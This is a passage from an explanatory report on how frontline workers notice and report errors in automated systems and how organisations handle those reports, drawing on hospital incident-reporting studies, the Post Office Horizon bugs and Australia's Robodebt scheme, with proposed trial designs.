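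|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted fact | A note gives a dose that the doctor never ordered | Often visible, if the worker knows the fact or checks the source | Visible only if another record holds the right value |
| Impossible instruction | A route runs through a locked gate | Visible at once | Usually invisible, unless the log records a failure |
| Repeated fault | A query returns zeros for many families | Visible to someone who meets it often and sees the inputs, or in pooled reports | Visible if it changes the data or someone recalculates old outputs |
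| Group-level bias | A score overstates the risk for one group | Rarely visible in one person's cases | Visible with group labels and trustworthy outcomes |
| Slow drift | A model goes out of date over two years | Rarely visible, since each week resembles the last | Changed inputs show early, lost accuracy only when outcomes arrive |

Workers have the clearest advantage over monitoring when a system gives an instruction that can't be carried out, because they see it fail when they try. They also do well when a system's output contradicts known facts, but only if they have the time and a source to check. Wrong abbreviations in discharge summaries are errors of this second kind, and doctors still missed most of them.

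Some errors should be easy for both workers and software to catch. For its first four months, the Allegheny tool showed a score of 0 for newborns, on a scale that starts at 1. Fogliato and colleagues attribute this to a limitation in the initial set-up, which the county fixed at the end of November 2016. A worker could see that 0 was not a real score, but a one-line check on the permitted range could also have caught the error. There is little reason to rely on workers to notice errors that software can catch this easily.

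Bias is much harder for both workers and monitoring to detect. Stapleton and colleagues had records on 35,697 children and still could not determine whether the screeners or the tool were more accurate, and no screener could have done so from memory. But an analyst also needs workers to explain what the statistics mean, as one screener did who thought an old prison term was irrelevant. If many screeners say the same, the county knows which feature of the model to examine.

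The first two rows of the table give some support to advocates of a reporting programme, but the evidence justifies a narrower programme than they sometimes describe. It would ask drivers about gates and nurses about doses, and leave bias and drift mainly to people who have the whole dataset. Those who doubt that workers can detect errors are right about the bottom two rows and partly right about the row above them.

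### A trial that would settle the matter

None of these studies tested workers and monitoring on the same errors. A better trial would plant known errors in the output of a deployed system and record whether workers, monitoring or both caught each one. The errors would have to be rare, perhaps one output in a hundred, since people behave differently when errors are common. The organisation's monitoring would run on the same outputs at its usual thresholds. Workers would have a button to flag a suspected error and a text field to describe it. A separate team that knew where the errors were would correct any that workers missed, before they could harm anyone.

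For each planted error, researchers would record whether the worker made the right decision, flagged the output, and gave a correct explanation. The Allegheny data contain only the decision. The trial should also show the system's inputs to a random half of the workers. This would test whether seeing the inputs helps workers find faults, as De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it might, or makes them less careful.

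The test would be a manageable size. Fifty workers who each handled 50 outputs a day would process 50,000 in 20 working days, including 500 planted errors. If workers alone found 20 per cent of these errors, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because one person's catches are not independent of each other. Because workers could find every error by flagging every output, researchers would also need to count false flags on the other 49,500 outputs.

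The most important result would be the share of errors that only the workers found. If workers caught half of the planted errors but monitoring also caught nearly all of those, a reporting programme would add little. It would add much more if workers caught only 15 per cent and monitoring missed all of them, even though the workers would have found fewer errors.

Bias and drift would need a different study design, because researchers can't plant them one output at a time. They could replay several years of old cases with a gradual change built in to see whether workers notice, but workers might take a replay less seriously than a real case. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to deliberately introduce faults into live child-protection decisions, and the same objection applies to sepsis alerts. Planting errors in live systems is more suitable for delivery routes or warehouse paths,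 where a caught error wastes a few minutes.

Parts of this design have precedents. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, compared doctors' own documents with unedited AI drafts and with drafts that doctors had corrected. This comparison makes it possible to separate the reviewer's contribution from the software's. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, Grimon and Mills randomly gave workers access to a risk score in real cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. An agency willing to randomise access to a score could also randomise whether its staff see the inputs.

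In the meantime, whenever organisations find a fault, they could search earlier help-desk tickets, emails and override notes to see whether a worker had mentioned it, and when. Allegheny County could still do this for the missing zeros of 2016, if it has kept those records.

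## Why do noticed errors go unreported?

Workers who notice a wrong output, and even correct it, often don't tell anyone who could change the system. They may fear the consequences, lack the time, expect nothing to come of it, or not realise that the system is at fault. Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Confidential reporting may reassure workers who fear the consequences, and a shorter report form may help a nurse who has little time, but neither helps a caseworker who thinks the claimant ticked the wrong box.

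### Nurses who fixed the problem and moved on

The most detailed evidence comes from hospitals and concerns ordinary process failures, not AI errors. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with twelve nurses. The researchers chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so an average hospital would probably have done no better.

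Of the 194 failures they saw, 166 were what they call problems, in which a nurse could not carry out a task as planned because something was missing, broken, late or in the way. For example, medicines had not arrived, or the kitchen had sent an ordinary meal to a diabetic patient. The other 28 were errors, which are tasks that someone did wrongly or needlessly even though the information to prevent this already existed. Problems outnumber errors partly because people notice an empty shelf but are unaware of their own errors while making them.

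For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurses got what they needed for the patient and did nothing more. One night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, along with a few extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but whoever stocked the linen did not learn about the shortage, and the other unit had less.

Only 7 per cent of responses drew anyone's attention to the cause, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted any attempt, including a word to a manager. In one of these cases, a new intensive-care nurse had transferred a sleeping two-year-old without moving the child off a specialised bed that the unit needed back. The nurse who received the child returned the bed and rang the intensive-care manager to explain the mistake, but began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

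The 7 per cent is close to the rate at which nurses report failures they notice, since they knew about any problem that had stopped their work. It may be a little low, because a nurse could have raised a problem after the observer left.

### How competence kept nurses quiet

Noticed errors go unreported partly because workers lack time. Nurses spent 33 minutes of an average eight-hour shift coping with failures, and nine out of ten nurses whom the researchers watched for a whole shift stayed on unpaid, for 45 minutes on average, to finish their work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a missing item takes up five minutes of a nurse's time every shift, and tracing the cause would take 30. The nurse would recover those 30 minutes after six shifts, but has to find them today, while a patient waits. Tucker and Edmondson describe a loop in which quick fixes use up the time nurses would need to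 prevent the next failure.

Nurses also took pride in coping. Seven of the nine who discussed it felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. Seventy per cent of the interviewees thought their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone, and a nurse who asked for help risked looking incompetent. Nurses who needed help usually asked someone they were close to, even if someone else was better placed to fix the cause.

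Hospitals encouraged this self-reliance for good reasons. They trained nurses to take personal responsibility for whatever went wrong, staffed units with little slack because nurses are expensive, and gave them autonomy by withdrawing managers from daily work. Withdrawing managers also removed the people most able to settle disputes with the pharmacy or the laundry. Managers were more likely to hear of problems when they were physically on the unit.

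Some nurses had given up suggesting changes. One recalled that colleagues used to, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." Twelve interviews can't establish how much of the silence came from a sense of futility and how much from pride or lack of time. But fear of formal punishment is an unlikely explanation in these cases, since a hospital is unlikely to discipline anyone for saying that the linen has run out.

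A later study by Tanya Hewitt and Samia Chreim suggests that many workers don't deliberately stay silent. ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving* explains that they found clinicians mostly "fix and forget", even when a problem keeps recurring and threatens safety. If so, the errors that are easiest to correct may be the least likely to be reported. A doctor can delete an invented symptom from an AI-drafted note in a second, and then has no remaining problem to complain about.

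### What happened when Tucker changed the work

Tucker then tested whether reorganising the work could change this behaviour. She had nurses prepare medicines in a simulated hospital where some supplies were missing. In the pilot, summarised in Mistake Bank's *Anita Tucker nurse study #2* (2013), 92 per cent of the nurses spoke up about the problems, but only about a third of those, or about 31 per cent of all the nurses, did so to improve the process. The others who spoke up wanted help with the immediate task or were explaining why they had not finished it. Counting every complaint as an attempt to fix the cause would therefore triple the figure.

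Tucker tested changes modelled on the Andon cord, which assembly-line workers pull to call for help. Tucker (2014), in *Work Design Drivers of Organizational Learning about Operational Failures*, lists three: blocking workarounds, providing a support person to help solve problems, and teaching nurses to see failures as waste that the hospital should remove. Tucker (2012), in *Fostering Organizational Learning*, reported that two of three changes in work design led nurses to do more to improve the process.

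*The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2016) tested how nurses respond to missing supplies when replacements are harder to get. Tucker randomly assigned half of the nurses to a room near a small pharmacy that stocked the two missing supplies, and half to a room far from it. Both rooms also contained unsuitable supplies that a nurse could use only by breaking hospital policy. The nurses far from the pharmacy were more likely to suggest an improvement, but less likely to solve the problem within policy.

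A second experiment again varied nurses' distance from the pharmacy, along with how easily they could reach the process owner, the person responsible for the supplies. Among nurses far from the pharmacy, those who could easily reach this person were more likely to follow the policy. Tucker concludes that hospitals could deliberately make failures harder to work around, as long as staff can easily reach someone who can deal with the failures.

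The experiments show that the effort of reporting matters relative to that of a workaround. Nurses with an easy fix had less reason to raise the problem. This also suggests a danger in locking an automated system's output, as some hospitals do with their risk scores. Staff who cannot override a score may complain about it more, but if they can't reach anyone responsible, they may instead enter false data to get the score they want. The experiments involved a short task and missing supplies, so they provide little evidence on whether people would keep making suggestions after a year of poor responses.

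### Comparing incident reports with patients' records

Researchers can measure under-reporting by searching patients' records for errors and then checking how many appear in the hospital's incident reports. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used this method at 14 Dutch hospitals. Reviewers found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care rather than by the patient's illness. Staff had reported ten of them (2.0 per cent), and including patients' complaints and legal claims raised the total to only 18 (3.6 per cent).

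The hospitals' staff had filed 5,592 usable reports, mostly about other patients or other events, so a hospital can receive many reports that cover few of its injuries. Other comparisons give somewhat different figures. A systematic review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* found that voluntary reports capture about 4 per cent of adverse events, while a Canadian study cited in *Incident reporting systems* found that they capture 15 per cent of incidents.

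Unlike these figures, two Australian studies separate errors that nobody noticed from errors that somebody noticed but did not report. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited the records of 3,291 patients at two Sydney hospitals and looked for signs that staff had caught each prescribing error. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, did the same with 7,785 records at two children's hospitals.

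| | Sydney teaching hospitals | Children's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Serious prescribing errors found at audit | 539 | 2,224 |
| Caught by staff | 118 (22%) | 580 (26%) |
| Reported | 7 (1.3%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Reported, as a share of those caught | about 6% | about 4% |

Staff missed most of the errors, which supports those who doubt workers' ability to detect them. But they left an even larger share of the errors they did notice unreported. If staff at the children's hospitals had noticed every serious error and reported the same share of those they noticed, the number of reports would have risen from 25 to about 96. If they had noticed no more errors but reported every one they noticed, it would have risen to 580.

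The reporting rates may look worse than they are. A pharmacist who corrects a dose before the patient receives it may see this as an ordinary part of the job, and the hospital may not want a form for every correction. Staff seem more likely to report errors that have caused harm. At the children's hospitals, staff caught seven of the 40 prescribing errors that had hurt a patient, and four of the 40 were reported, though these numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. But the same hospitals had no reports for any of 144 harmful errors that observers saw when nurses were giving medicines.

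### Not seeing the event as reportable

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by HHS OIG, estimated that hospitals' systems had captured only 14 per cent of harm to patients in Medicare, the American public programme for older people. When inspectors asked why the other events were missing, hospital administrators classified 61 per cent of all harm events as ones that staff did not perceive as reportable, and 25 per cent as ones that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. About 71 per cent of the missing events (61 ÷ 86) therefore went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable.

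A 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found better coverage, but it also counted hospitals' other surveillance systems, so the improvement is weak evidence about staff reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the follow-up covered 266 harm events. Of these, 49 per cent were missing from every system, and the status of another 16 per cent was unclear. Staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missing events to be harm, and 18 per cent were of a kind the hospital did not normally record.

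These answers strongly support clearer definitions, but they are weaker evidence against fear as a reason for not reporting. They came from the hospitals, not from the staff involved speaking in confidence. An administrator can easily tell a federal inspector that an event fell outside the definition, but is less likely to know or admit that a nurse was afraid of the ward manager.

Staff can often describe errors that they have not reported. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* compared a review of patients' records with staff interviews about the benefits and drawbacks of a hospital's prescribing software. Staff described the same types of medication error that the review found. They talked about errors that "could" or "might" happen and about other people's near misses, which let them share what they knew without admitting anything. The paper compared the types of error,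 not the number of each, but it suggests that a hospital can learn a good deal by asking its staff.

### Fear and silence at work

Edmondson uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared drug errors in eight hospital units, where the recorded rates differed about tenfold. Better-led units had more recorded errors, although she had expected them to have fewer. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to discuss errors, and interviews by a researcher who did not know the error rates supported her explanation. With only eight units, other differences between them could have contributed.

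For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin asked 40 employees in several industries about staying silent at work. Eighty-five per cent could recall a time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They mentioned fear of being labelled negatively and fear of damaging a relationship more often than fear of retaliation, and about a quarter said speaking up would have been futile. The first two fears resemble the nurses' worry about looking incompetent, and a promise of immunity from formal discipline would not remove them.

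Surveys often make it hard to tell whether staff stay silent because they are afraid or because they expect to be ignored. *The Silent Treatment*, a study of American nurses, concerns risks that safety tools such as checklists and automated medication dispensers reveal but staff do not discuss. Fifty-eight per cent of the nurses had been in situations where it was unsafe to speak up or they could not get others to listen. A hospital would need to know which applied, since confidentiality might help nurses who feel unsafe but would do nothing about a doctor who ignores warnings.

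Evidence from hospitals also probably understates how much fear discourages reporting in warehouses. A hospital worker who reports missing linen doesn't reveal anyone's secret, but a warehouse picker who reports an error may reveal a forbidden workaround.

### When workers do not know that software is at fault

A nurse who sees a wrong dose on a screen may not know whether a doctor chose it, a menu defaulted to it or an algorithm recommended it. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports what 25 clinicians and support staff at three Sydney hospitals said about errors that electronic records had made possible, such as picking the wrong dose from a drop-down list. Some said that nurses found these errors hard to detect because they had to work out what the doctor had meant to prescribe. The paper cites earlier research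 in which hospital staff had detected only 13 per cent of 493 such errors before the researchers arrived.

Yet the specialists who maintained the records depended heavily on these clinicians. One pharmacist on the team said that no alert flagged such errors, so clinicians had to report them. The team could then search the records for the same problem elsewhere. Clinicians did not need to identify the cause correctly, because someone with access to more data could test their explanation.

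AI makes it even harder to tell what caused an error. At MedStar Health, an American hospital group, staff can mark an incident report as involving AI. Raj Ratwani, who directs its centre for human factors, calls this "a weak solution" because staff may blame an AI error on something else (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026). For instance, a doctor who doesn't know that software drafted a note may blame a missing allergy on a colleague's careless typing. The report would then reach the hospital but not the people who could correct the software.

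Duke Health, another American hospital group, is adding a similar flag, together with an inbox for AI problems that do not threaten safety. Clinicians who understand AI will help review the reports. These measures help because it is difficult to find all the reports about one tool when the form has no place to mention AI. But Duke manages more than 100 algorithms, and the flag does not identify which one was involved, so reviewers still have to work that out. Neither hospital group has shown that the flag increases the number of errors staff report.

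### When agreeing takes less effort than objecting

Some systems also make disagreeing with an output more work than accepting it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, focusing on the entry for Avola, rule-based software that applies welfare law to applicants' details and advises caseworkers on whether they are eligible. Caseworkers make the final decision, but a legal adviser from a civil-society organisation pointed out that they may be short of time and have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check whenever they depart from Avola's advice.

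Suppose that writing a justification takes ten minutes and a caseworker has doubts about five cases a day. Acting on every doubt would take 50 minutes a day, while agreeing with Avola would take no extra time. The caseworker would sensibly object only when fairly sure, and the weaker doubts, which might have formed a pattern across many caseworkers, would go unrecorded. The justifications also go to people who, as the adviser described it, judge whether the caseworker was justified in departing from Avola's advice, which is a different task from finding out why the advice was bad.

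This is an outsider's account of the incentives and does not measure their effect. The study's eight participants came from the city, the municipal ombudsman and civil-society groups, and none was a caseworker. Requiring reasons also discourages arbitrary decisions about people's income. The city could reduce the imbalance by asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where caseworkers agreed with Avola.

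### When nobody nearby can change the system

An outside contractor developed Avola, and a product owner at the city manages its maintenance, so a caseworker's observation would have to reach the product owner and then the contractor before anyone changed a rule. An internal assessment that de Troya and colleagues obtained mentions incident reports to the contractor, but one participant could not tell whether these describe wrong decisions or are only technical logs.

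The city sorts citizens' complaints by department and gives each to the caseworker responsible, who can correct that decision but cannot change Avola. The internal assessment also shows that the city did not track error rates and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues warn that the city may therefore be handling complaints one at a time and missing any pattern, though they did not find that this had happened.

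Workers who think reporting is futile can be right in such a setting. Some of Kinlay's interviewees said certain errors would remain because the hospital could not change how the commercial software was built. Clinicians who have heard this several times have good reason to stop reporting. Contracts may add to the problem, since Ratwani says vendors of electronic records typically have clauses that leave the liability with the hospital. If AI vendors have similar terms, they lose less from an uncorrected fault and have less reason to look for reports.

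### Which obstacle matters most

The best-supported explanation for unreported ordinary process failures is that workers lack time and are used to solving problems themselves. The nurses knew about the failures and had little reason to fear formal discipline, but they still reported very few. Tucker's experiment strengthens this explanation, because changing the difficulty of the workaround changed how often nurses suggested improvements.

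Not knowing the cause of a problem is probably a more important reason for silence about automated systems than about missing supplies, but this depends on the kind of error. A driver at a locked gate knows that the map is wrong, and is more likely to stay silent for lack of time or a useful way to report it. Fear is a stronger reason when a report would reveal a broken rule or annoy the person who sets the worker's shifts. A sense of futility usually develops later, after people have reported something and seen no result, so a new reporting programme may look successful until its first reporters lose patience.

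The evidence on remedies rarely separates these explanations. *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Sue Evans and colleagues, 2007) tested a package in six South Australian hospitals that included training, more ways to report, changes to the handling of reports and better feedback. Inpatient units that received it gained about 60 reports per 10,000 bed-days relative to comparison units, or roughly 44 a year for a ward with 20 occupied beds. The increase is worthwhile, but it could have come from any part of the package, and the researchers did not assign the units at random.

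Inviting more suggestions can also backfire. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) randomly selected hospitals for a programme in which senior managers observed frontline work, asked staff for ideas and helped carry them out. On average, the programme made performance worse. Work areas did better when they concentrated on easily solved problems and when a senior manager was responsible for getting them solved. The study measured performance, not the number of reports, but it suggests a risk in collecting more observations than anyone has time to deal with.

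### A trial that would separate the explanations

A better trial would change one obstacle at a time among workers who had noticed the same kinds of error. It could test four changes:

| Obstacle | Change to test | Expected effect if the obstacle matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | An outside body removes names before the employer sees a report | More reports that mention a workaround or the worker's own mistake |
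| Effort | Workers get a one-tap button that attaches the case, and paid time to use it | More reports of small errors that are easy to fix |
| Futility | A named person replies within a week and later explains what changed | Little difference at first, then fewer people who stop reporting |
| Not knowing | The screen identifies the automated system and shows its inputs | More reports that correctly blame the system |

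Researchers could switch each of the four changes on or off at random in each ward or depot, giving 16 combinations. Each change would be in place at half of the workplaces, so every workplace would contribute to all four comparisons. The design would also show whether two changes work only together, as they might if workers need both confidentiality and time.

Suppose workers now report 5 per cent of the errors they notice, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, they would need about 430 noticed errors with the change being tested and 430 without it. If workers notice only 26 per cent of errors, as at the Australian children's hospitals, the trial would have to include about 3,300 errors. In practice it would need more, because colleagues in the same workplace influence each other.

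To count the errors that workers noticed but did not report, interviewers outside the management chain could speak confidentially to a few workers at the end of each shift. They would ask whether any output had looked wrong, whom the worker had told and, if nobody, why not. Because the questions might prompt people to report, the interviewers should wait until the end of the trial to interview workers at some workplaces.

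## What do organisations do with the reports they receive?

A report can reach the right organisation without changing the system that made the error. Whoever reads it may assume that the sender made a mistake, correct only that case, or prefer not to find out more. If this happens often, doubling the number of reports will achieve little.

The best evidence comes from court cases and public inquiries, which can force organisations to hand over internal records. This sample is biased because faults that are fixed quickly don't lead to inquiries, so we can use it to explain how organisations mishandle reports but not to estimate how often they do.

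### Shortfalls at the post office counter

Horizon is accounting software, not AI. Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing it in branches in late 1999, and the technology company Fujitsu maintained it. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent contractors, record each sale and each delivery of cash on Horizon. At the end of a trading period, they count the branch's money and stock. If Horizon shows more than they counted, the branch has a shortfall.

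Subpostmasters' contract made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office demanded repayment of unexplained shortfalls and prosecuted many people for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on figures from the Horizon IT system. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) introduces 17 first-hand accounts of how this affected subpostmasters and their families.

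Some of the shortfalls came from the software. The subpostmaster Alan Bates and more than 500 others sued the Post Office. The judge's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 faults with effects in various years from 1999 to 2018. Several of the faults did not affect branch accounts.

Subpostmasters could often tell that something was wrong by counting the cash in the drawer, but they were much less able to tell why. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes a bug from 2010 that affected about 60 branches. If a user pressed "cancel" at a certain point while closing a trading period and then carried on, an existing discrepancy disappeared from the counter screen but stayed in the central accounts. No message appeared, so the branch wrongly seemed to balance.

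### Where the calls went

Subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls rang a helpline. The Post Office's helpline handled business questions, and calls that seemed technical went to Fujitsu, whose first-line staff passed the harder ones to a specialist support team. Fujitsu kept two kinds of record that subpostmasters could not see. It opened a PEAK for each incident it investigated, and it described recurring problems in Known Error Logs, with instructions for support staff on how to recognise and handle each fault.

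The Post Office's accounting staff could also correct a branch's accounts without involving Fujitsu's engineers, by issuing a transaction correction, an entry that cancels a mistaken one. This fixes the accounts but does not change the software.

These logs show that calls from branches mattered. Fraser found that many PEAKs had begun with a call, although the Post Office argued at the trial that Fujitsu's automatic checks had found several of the bugs without one. In August 2010, for instance, two tills in one branch each recorded the same £410 pouch of coins. Horizon was supposed to check whether someone had already entered the pouch, but the query used the wrong name for the pouch number, so every pouch looked new. Fujitsu's automatic checks did not catch the error, and the subpostmaster could not reverse the entry because Horizon did not allow it. Fujitsu applied a fix in January 2011.

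### The Dalmellington bug, from report to fix

In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to move £8,000 to an outreach branch, a part-time service in a place too small for its own post office. Horizon had not properly closed an earlier process when it logged the user out, so the delivery screen stayed open after the transfer. Three further presses of "enter" each repeated the transaction, bringing the total to £32,000.

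Fujitsu opened a PEAK on 13 October. Its engineers searched for pouch numbers that appeared more than once and by December had found 112 possible occurrences since February 2010. Of these, 65 were in the first year, and each later year had between 6 and 16. Fujitsu released a fix in January 2016, about three months after the report and almost six years after the first occurrence.

Either the Post Office or the subpostmaster had reversed 108 of the 112 at the time. Two of the other four, for £25,000 and £2,500, were at branches without an outreach service, and the Post Office concluded that separate pouches there had carried the same number. Fraser found that no subpostmaster had ended up paying for this bug. The Post Office had handled complaints well, but Fujitsu's specialist team had received only one call about the bug, in 2015, and neither company knew the bug existed until late that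 year.

Accounting staff who handled corrections one at a time could reasonably have blamed the clerks. A witness for the Post Office accepted that a clerk who enters a pouch twice by accident leaves the same trace as the bug. The Post Office's expert said that staff used the correction process for cash deliveries about 20,000 times a year. At that rate, there would be about 120,000 corrections over six years, and roughly one in a thousand would have involved this bug. The search that exposed the bug was simple, but nobody had a reason to run it until one case reached someone who wondered how it could have happened.

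### Two branches, a write-off and a lost year

Another bug shows how much depended on which organisation received the report. A change to how Horizon archived old data left some records from late 2010 in a table that it used to prepare branch accounts. When the same trading period came round a year later, Horizon treated those records as current and gave the affected branches a wrong opening balance.

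The two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them to the Post Office. Its staff could see the effect in their own system and wrote off the loss or gain, but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The error recurred the following year. This time one branch's report reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and engineers had found the cause by 28 February. They identified 14 affected branches, including one with a loss of £9,799.88 and another with a gain of £3,100. The fix reached every branch on 29 October.

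This timeline comes from a note by Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer. Fraser called it somewhat disingenuous, because Jenkins seemed to blame others for the delay and subpostmasters could not choose which company handled their reports. Even so, an organisation did act on a front-line report here and corrected an automated system. Engineers diagnosed the fault in three days when they received a report of it, whereas a report of the same fault to accountants led only to a write-off.

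### Why more calls would not have been enough

Better routing of subpostmasters' reports about Horizon would not have been enough, because the Post Office had other reasons to disbelieve them. These reasons mattered most when it was demanding money from the subpostmasters.

In the delivery map example, each independent flag multiplied the odds of a wrong pin by 12, because drivers flagged wrong pins much more often than right ones. Suppose a receiver thinks that a careless or dishonest subpostmaster would blame Horizon just as readily as an innocent one. Each call then multiplies the odds of a software fault by 1, so odds of 1 to 999 are still 1 to 999 after a hundred calls. The receiver will change their mind only if someone looks for evidence that a careless clerk would be unlikely to produce, such as a process that Horizon failed to close.

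Several features of the system prevented that. Many subpostmasters recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem, which hid the pattern from the people best able to describe it. Courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

Admitting a fault could also harm an organisation far more than fixing it would. The bug that hid discrepancies behind the "cancel" button came to light partly through a call on 13 September 2010 about £109. Fujitsu had a tested fix by 14 October, and the Post Office corrected the affected accounts. Yet Fraser knew of no occasion before July 2016 when the Post Office had acknowledged the bug. Post Office and Fujitsu staff who met in autumn 2010 believed the report, but the notes of their meeting, which came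 out in the litigation, record a warning that wider knowledge of the bug could damage branches' confidence in Horizon, affect current court cases and help subpostmasters to blame the software for later discrepancies.

### What the court and the inquiry found

In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. It found that the version introduced in 2010 was better but still had significant bugs, and that both versions could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

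Nobody had identified the Dalmellington bug before 2015, but Fujitsu had long known about another bug that could double a transfer of cash between two stocks in the same branch. Fujitsu's Anne Chambers wrote in February 2006 that the problem was already years old and affected several branches in a typical week. Fraser dates its effects from 2000 to 2010 and found no sign that Fujitsu or the Post Office had told subpostmasters about it. A warning could have helped them recognise the fault and defend themselves if the Post Office asked for money.

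Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published Volume 1 of its report in July 2025. The volume deals mainly with the human impact and compensation, but it also concludes that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office continued to treat Horizon's data as accurate anyway. Its chair, Nigel Railton, responded that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office (2025)).

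The detailed history of who knew what will come in five further volumes. In July 2026, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that these were still some months from completion and that he would publish them together. They do not seem to have appeared since. He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he criticises in Volumes 2 and 3, and must consider their replies before he publishes, so the findings about individuals could still change.

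### Robodebt and the fortnight that never happened

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, began it in 2015. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared it with the income the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had declared all their income.

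Averaging annual income over fortnights works only for people with steady pay. Suppose a casual worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and truthfully declares no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The annual total of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the software calculates $6,500 of undeclared income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that averaging as used in the scheme did not produce accurate results or comply with social security law.

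Staff recognised this early. The department had previously used mismatches in tax data to pick about 20,000 cases a year for compliance officers to check by hand, so experienced officers knew how often a mismatch had an innocent explanation. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), a guide to the inquiry's evidence, describes the warnings of one of them, Colleen Taylor. In early 2016 Taylor wrote to her supervisor and to the Compliance Help Desk, which answered staff questions about procedure. She objected that staff had to ignore evidence that a person owed nothing, and called this "a fraudulent act".

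Taylor tried again in February 2017 by emailing Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official. She had begun to suspect that others were misleading Campbell about the scheme, and her email explained how much the method of calculating debts had changed in 18 months. She had now done nearly everything a reporting guide might ask: she had identified the fault correctly, put it in writing and gone over the heads of the people who had not acted. According to The Canberra Times, no one heeded her warnings, and she retired in mid-2017.

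Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, says that she also objected to averaging casual workers' incomes. Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* that, according to Blake, her team leader told her in mid-2016 that she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. Blake also alleges that managers checked more of her work after she gave evidence to the Royal Commission in 2023. These are claims in her lawsuit against the government, not court findings. If her account of the team leader's response is true, the team leader treated a report about the system as a question of whether the employee was willing to do the job.

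The government already had the information that more emails like Taylor's would have given it. In November 2014, before the scheme began, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that averaging did not accord with the law. Two colleagues made similar points in January 2015. In July 2017 the tax office asked the Department of Human Services to stop using the tax office's data until the department could give assurances about how it was using them. The scheme continued until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not by themselves prove a debt.

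By then the scheme had recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.8 billion in refunds and compensation, according to The New Daily (2024). An official investigation later found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times, including by failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints.

### An independent investigator with incomplete evidence

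The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates federal agencies, also opened an inquiry into Robodebt in January 2017, after complaints from outside groups and press coverage. The department paused the scheme to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it resumed.

The Ombudsman had based that conclusion on misleading information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the investigation. According to the Royal Commission, Wilson did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. When the department later handed over the advice, it falsely said that the scheme had changed since 2014, and it withheld the lawyers' instructions, which would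 have shown that this was untrue.

Macdonald notes that Wilson had raised concerns herself, in a January 2015 email questioning the "smoothing" of income. Two years later, the government had announced the savings and sent out the debts, and admitting the problem would have had far worse consequences. Her case suggests that the same official can speak up about a problem while a scheme is being planned and cover it up once the scheme is running.

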